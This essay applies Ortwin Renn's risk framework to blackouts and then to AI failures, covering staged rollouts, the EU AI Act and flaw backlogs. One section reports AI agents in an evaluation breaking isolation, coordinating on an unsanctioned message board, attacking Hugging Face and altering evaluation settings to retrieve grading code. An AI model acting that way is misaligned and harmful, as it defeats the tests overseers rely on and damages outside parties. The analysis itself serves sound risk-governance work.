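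The organisational measures include mobile equipment, rapid-response teams, shelters, emergency plans with regular exercises, cooperation between sectors and a clear chain of responsibility. In a power cut, a mobile generator is useful only if someone has decided where it goes first, and that decision leads to the social component. In another chapter of the book, Gabriele Fohr asks whether people can agree in advance on a minimum level of service and on how to share resources in a blackout. Fohr argues that energy models alone are not enough to answer this, and proposes combining them with public deliberation.

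Suppose a town is deliberating about how much backup power to buy. When the national grid fails, the town can generate 20 megawatts. Hospitals, water pumps and emergency services need 12, which leaves 8. Care homes, phone masts and refrigerated food stores need another 14, so the town is 6 megawatts short. Schmitz, Flachsbarth and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Security and Resilience*, stress that there is a trade-off between greater resilience and system cost. Suppose that closing the gap for 20 years costs €5 million and would prevent €50 million of damage in a long blackout. If at most one such blackout occurs in that time, the expected savings exceed the cost when the chance of one is above 5 ÷ 50, or 10%.

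The engineers may not know whether the chance is 3% or 30%. At 3%, the expected saving is €1.5 million, so the town would overspend by €3.5 million. At 30%, the expected saving is €15 million, and refusing to buy would cost the town a net €10 million. The council can see without a precise probability that under-protection is the more expensive mistake in this case. This partly answers Aven's objection that nobody can allocate money sensibly without some idea of how likely events are, since a rough range may be enough.

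However, the totals don't show that taxpayers would pay for the generators, while care-home residents would suffer most without them. Renn wants the affected groups to negotiate this trade-off. They would also need to consider other towns, because if every town in the region bought diesel generators, they would all need the same fuel tankers in the same week. Batteries and local solar panels might cost more but would not depend on fuel deliveries.

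Renn argues that in a polycrisis, a society should aim to become less vulnerable and live more sustainably instead of preserving the status quo. Many residents in a blackout, however, would want the status quo restored. A society may have good reasons to change how it produces and uses energy, but "sustainable" expresses a judgement about how people ought to live. Under Renn's own scheme, the public should debate that judgement, and engineers should not settle it by including sustainability in the definition of resilience.

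## Preparing for AI failures that cannot be predicted

Renn has written at length about power cuts but only briefly about artificial intelligence (AI). His work on digital technology is mostly about sustainability. In 2021 he published a paper on digitalisation with Grischa Beier and Pia-Johanna Schweizer. They recommended a precautionary approach because flexible digital services can create dependencies that are hard to reverse unless people notice them early, according to a summary by IASS, Renn's institute at the time (*The Opportunities and Risks of Digitalisation for Sustainable Development*, 2021). *Risks and opportunities of the digital transformation* (2022), by Renn, Beier and Matthess, concentrates on the gap between rich and poor countries and mentions AI only as one of several technologies that could help industry reuse materials.

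Renn addresses AI most directly in a short chapter he wrote with Schweizer for a report by the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences (BBAW, 2021). They discuss AI mainly as a tool for spotting emerging risks, which are new dangers, or new combinations of old ones, that people know little about. Such risks often produce weak signals before they cause serious harm, and AI can search far more data for these signals than people can. But few past cases exist to train it on, and nobody knows exactly what it should look for. Many of the patterns it finds will be coincidences, so Schweizer and Renn want people to set the criteria for telling signals from noise.

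They also wrote that only human intelligence had so far invented hypotheses to explain surprises. That claim is now outdated, since AI systems produce original research. Their view that people must make the moral judgement about how to respond has held up better, because it concerns who has the authority to decide. Many Germans seem to agree. acatech's *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026), a survey Renn co-directs, found that the public accepts AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker.

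Renn does not appear to have published a developed position on how to prepare for AI failures, so the applications below are inferences from the 2005 framework, not his own conclusions. In his June 2025 lecture, he included climate change, corruption and political polarisation in his list of systemic risks, but not AI. The published description of his March 2026 interview, EXALT Podcast's *What hope do we have of tackling the polycrisis?* (2026), does not mention AI either.

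### A new model as an uncertain risk

In Renn's terms, an AI model is a risk agent, and the people and organisations that rely on it are the risk-absorbing system. Some of the model's flaws are of a known kind. For example, Isabella Hermann and Günter Stock point out in another chapter of the BBAW report that a model trained on scans from one group of patients may fail on another, because small differences in the patients or images can cause errors. A hospital can build robustness against such failures by testing the model on its own scans and having doctors check doubtful results.

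A new model may also behave in ways that nobody has thought to test for. For such cases, the framework calls for precaution with the model and resilience among its users. Suppose a hospital group uses AI to read 1,000 scans a day and switches to a new model that misreads 4% of them. If the staff take ten days to notice, the model will have misread 400 scans. If the group had started the new model on 50 scans a day and kept the old one for the rest, the new model would have misread 20, and the group could easily have switched back.

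Some releases are impossible to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy.

Small trials also miss rare flaws. If the new model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 scans, a 30-day trial with 50 scans a day has only a 14% chance of including one. In full use, the error would occur about every ten days. A trial of one model reveals little about how it will behave among others. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes scenarios in electricity grids and social welfare in which the danger arises from interactions between several AI systems.

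The hospital group needs resilience against failures that the trial misses. This requires another way to read urgent scans, doctors who can read them unaided, and a supplier who can repair the model quickly.

Manual fallback can fail because people lose skills they leave to automation. Hermann and Stock describe an "automation paradox" in which people regard automated processes as safer than human ones until something goes wrong and a human has to step in. Pilots who rely on automation can lose their ability to navigate and diagnose errors, which is why American and European aviation authorities stress manual training. Similarly, a radiologist who has not read a scan unaided for three years may be unable to take over when an AI system fails. The hospital would then have low objective resilience, in Renn's terms, even though its managers felt prepared.

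### What the EU AI Act means by systemic risk

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses Renn's term "systemic risk" with a different meaning. It places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act ties this risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the firms and products that build on the model.

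Renn's definition depends instead on how systems are connected. In 2022 he and several co-authors described systemic risks as highly complex, uncertain and ambiguous, with effects outside the system where they began. *New Solutions for Addressing Systemic Risks* (2020), from his institute, the IASS, gives cyber security as an example. On this definition, a small model that controls switches across a power grid could pose a systemic risk even if its training took a thousandth of the computing power set as the Act's threshold. A huge model might pose none if it were not connected to anything important.

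Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, also find the AI Act's notion of systemic risk too narrow. They distinguish four levels: one widely used model fails, several models fail together, a model becomes part of a large online platform, or a model becomes part of an institution such as a bank or police force. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however simple their technology. In a 2025 draft, they add that large-scale discrimination and false statements by AI may fall outside the AI Act, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced models.

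This criticism is fair when applied to the definition but a little unfair to the Act as a whole. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes an explanatory passage of the Act that mentions interaction between systems and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold.

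A deeper difference is that the Act defines "risk" more narrowly than the IRGC does, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An assessor who follows the Act's wording has no obvious place to record that a model might do something nobody has imagined.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from the developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

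Part of the break-in was foreseeable, since testers isolate agents because one might act outside the test. It was harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate, or why they would. Like Fukushima, the break-in is better evidence of how failures spread than of hazards no one could have imagined.

Precaution would probably have helped most. A tester can start with a few dozen agents, confirm that they are isolated, and only then add more. That might not prevent an escape, but it would limit the number of agents involved, even if the tester had not predicted the message board.

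Hugging Face could not take precautions with another company's agents, so it had to rely on its own defences. Ordinary protection against intruders is a robustness measure, useful whether the intruder is a person or a program. Resilience would include the ability to cut off compromised accounts quickly and restore clean copies of files. The platform's users could also keep verified copies of the models they depend on, so they could keep working during an investigation.

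According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This is a serious problem for precaution, which relies on tests to show when to stop. If a model can alter its own test, a good result may mean very little. Testers therefore need to keep the settings and scoring out of the model's reach.

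### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reported that the number of newly recorded software vulnerabilities had more than doubled, to over 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled as well, to about 1,400.

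VulnCheck also examined a public ledger of flaws found by AI, which the developer Anthropic maintains. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026), the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Only about 4% had therefore been fixed, although some of the reports may have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

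The flaws were in the software before anyone discovered them. The danger is that attackers will learn of a flaw, or find it with similar tools, before anyone repairs it. Schweizer and Renn warn in the BBAW report that more data does not automatically mean more information, and that applies here. A maintainer who receives 20 reports a week and can fix 10 will have a backlog of 520 after a year. Another 20 reports a week would mostly lengthen the queue.

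Once someone reports a flaw, it becomes a known threat, and repairing it is a robustness measure. The capacity to repair flaws quickly is closer to resilience, because it helps with flaws nobody has found yet. In this example, a second maintainer would stop the backlog from growing. Better sorting would also help, since attackers use so few of the flaws, though nobody can be sure in advance which ones. Meanwhile, users need to be able to disconnect a vulnerable program and do the work another way.

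Precaution could slow the arrival of new reports. A developer might give a powerful flaw-finding model to maintainers before releasing it more widely, and send them the most dangerous findings first. But holding back the rest would leave users unaware of flaws that attackers might discover independently.

### Societal resilience or limits on AI

These events are relevant to a dispute about where to concentrate effort. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. If they are right, many organisations will adopt new models gradually, and some failures will be discovered while few people are exposed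 to them. Slow adoption would then provide some of the benefits of a staged release without anyone planning it.

To address the risk at its source, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This is close to Renn's idea of precaution as a series of small steps.

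The suggested measure is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It also seems inadequate by Renn's criteria for poorly understood risk agents, because it does not measure persistence, spread or reversibility. Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if one ran on a single company's computers and anyone could download the other.

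Under Renn's scheme, an uncertain risk calls for both limits at the source and resilience. The break-in supports such limits, because Hugging Face had no control over how OpenAI tested its agents. The case for resilience is that limits on future models would not repair the backlog of flaws that existing models have already found.

Resilience and limits on AI still compete for money and political attention. If institutions can't adapt as fast as AI improves, limits would give them more time. Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance*, argue that competition among states and companies undermines resilience, partly because it often rewards speed over safety. An agreed limit could ease that pressure, but it would need the cooperation of every developer near the frontier, including those that expect to gain by refusing.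 A hospital, by contrast, can train its staff to work without AI whether or not anyone else cooperates. Resilience is therefore the more dependable place to start, though it is not a substitute for limits.

### Objections to relying on resilience

Some harms would be impossible to recover from. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that regulation based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI. Howell therefore favours rules for specific uses, redress for victims and insurance. This approach is reasonable when the victims survive and the insurer can pay, but no payment could make up for the collapse of a society.

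Renn's framework allows for this objection, since it calls for precaution where harm is irreversible. Gradual harm is harder to deal with. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a review of 86 documents, includes irreversible changes to social structures and human relationships among its 13 categories of risk. It also concludes that systemic risks from AI tend to build up over time. People would have time to respond to such a change, but no one might ever declare an emergency, so regular checks on what an organisation can still do without AI would be more useful than an emergency plan.

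Another objection is that relying on a few models makes systems fail at the same time. Suppose a bank has two fraud-detection systems, each of which fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If both systems depend on one underlying model and fail whenever it does, the bank will have no working system on three or four days a year. Even models from different developers may fail together, which is the second level that Hacker and colleagues describe.

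The bank has to check what its systems have in common, as the pharmacist did with the two treatments. The most independent alternative may be an older program or a team of people, and it will often be slower and more expensive. The bank also cannot see how many other banks depend on the same model, so a regulator would have to collect that information.

The hardest objection is that an AI system, unlike a flood, can adapt to defences. Renn's scheme also covers hazards that adapt, since terrorism is one of his examples of an uncertain risk. In the BBAW report, he and Schweizer note that safety researchers recommend "red teaming" for critical infrastructure such as nuclear plants and oil platforms. A red team looks for weaknesses and forces its colleagues to state their basic assumptions. This is useful preparation for an adaptive opponent, which will exploit those assumptions.

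Some resilience measures also work however an attack unfolds. An AI system cannot easily corrupt a back-up stored offline or prevent trained nurses from keeping records on paper. But it might hide a failure for so long that nobody thinks to use the back-up, and a modern economy cannot keep a paper version of everything. More capable systems will probably find ways around more of the defences within their reach, so this objection grows stronger as AI improves. It is the best reason to combine resilience with limits at the source.
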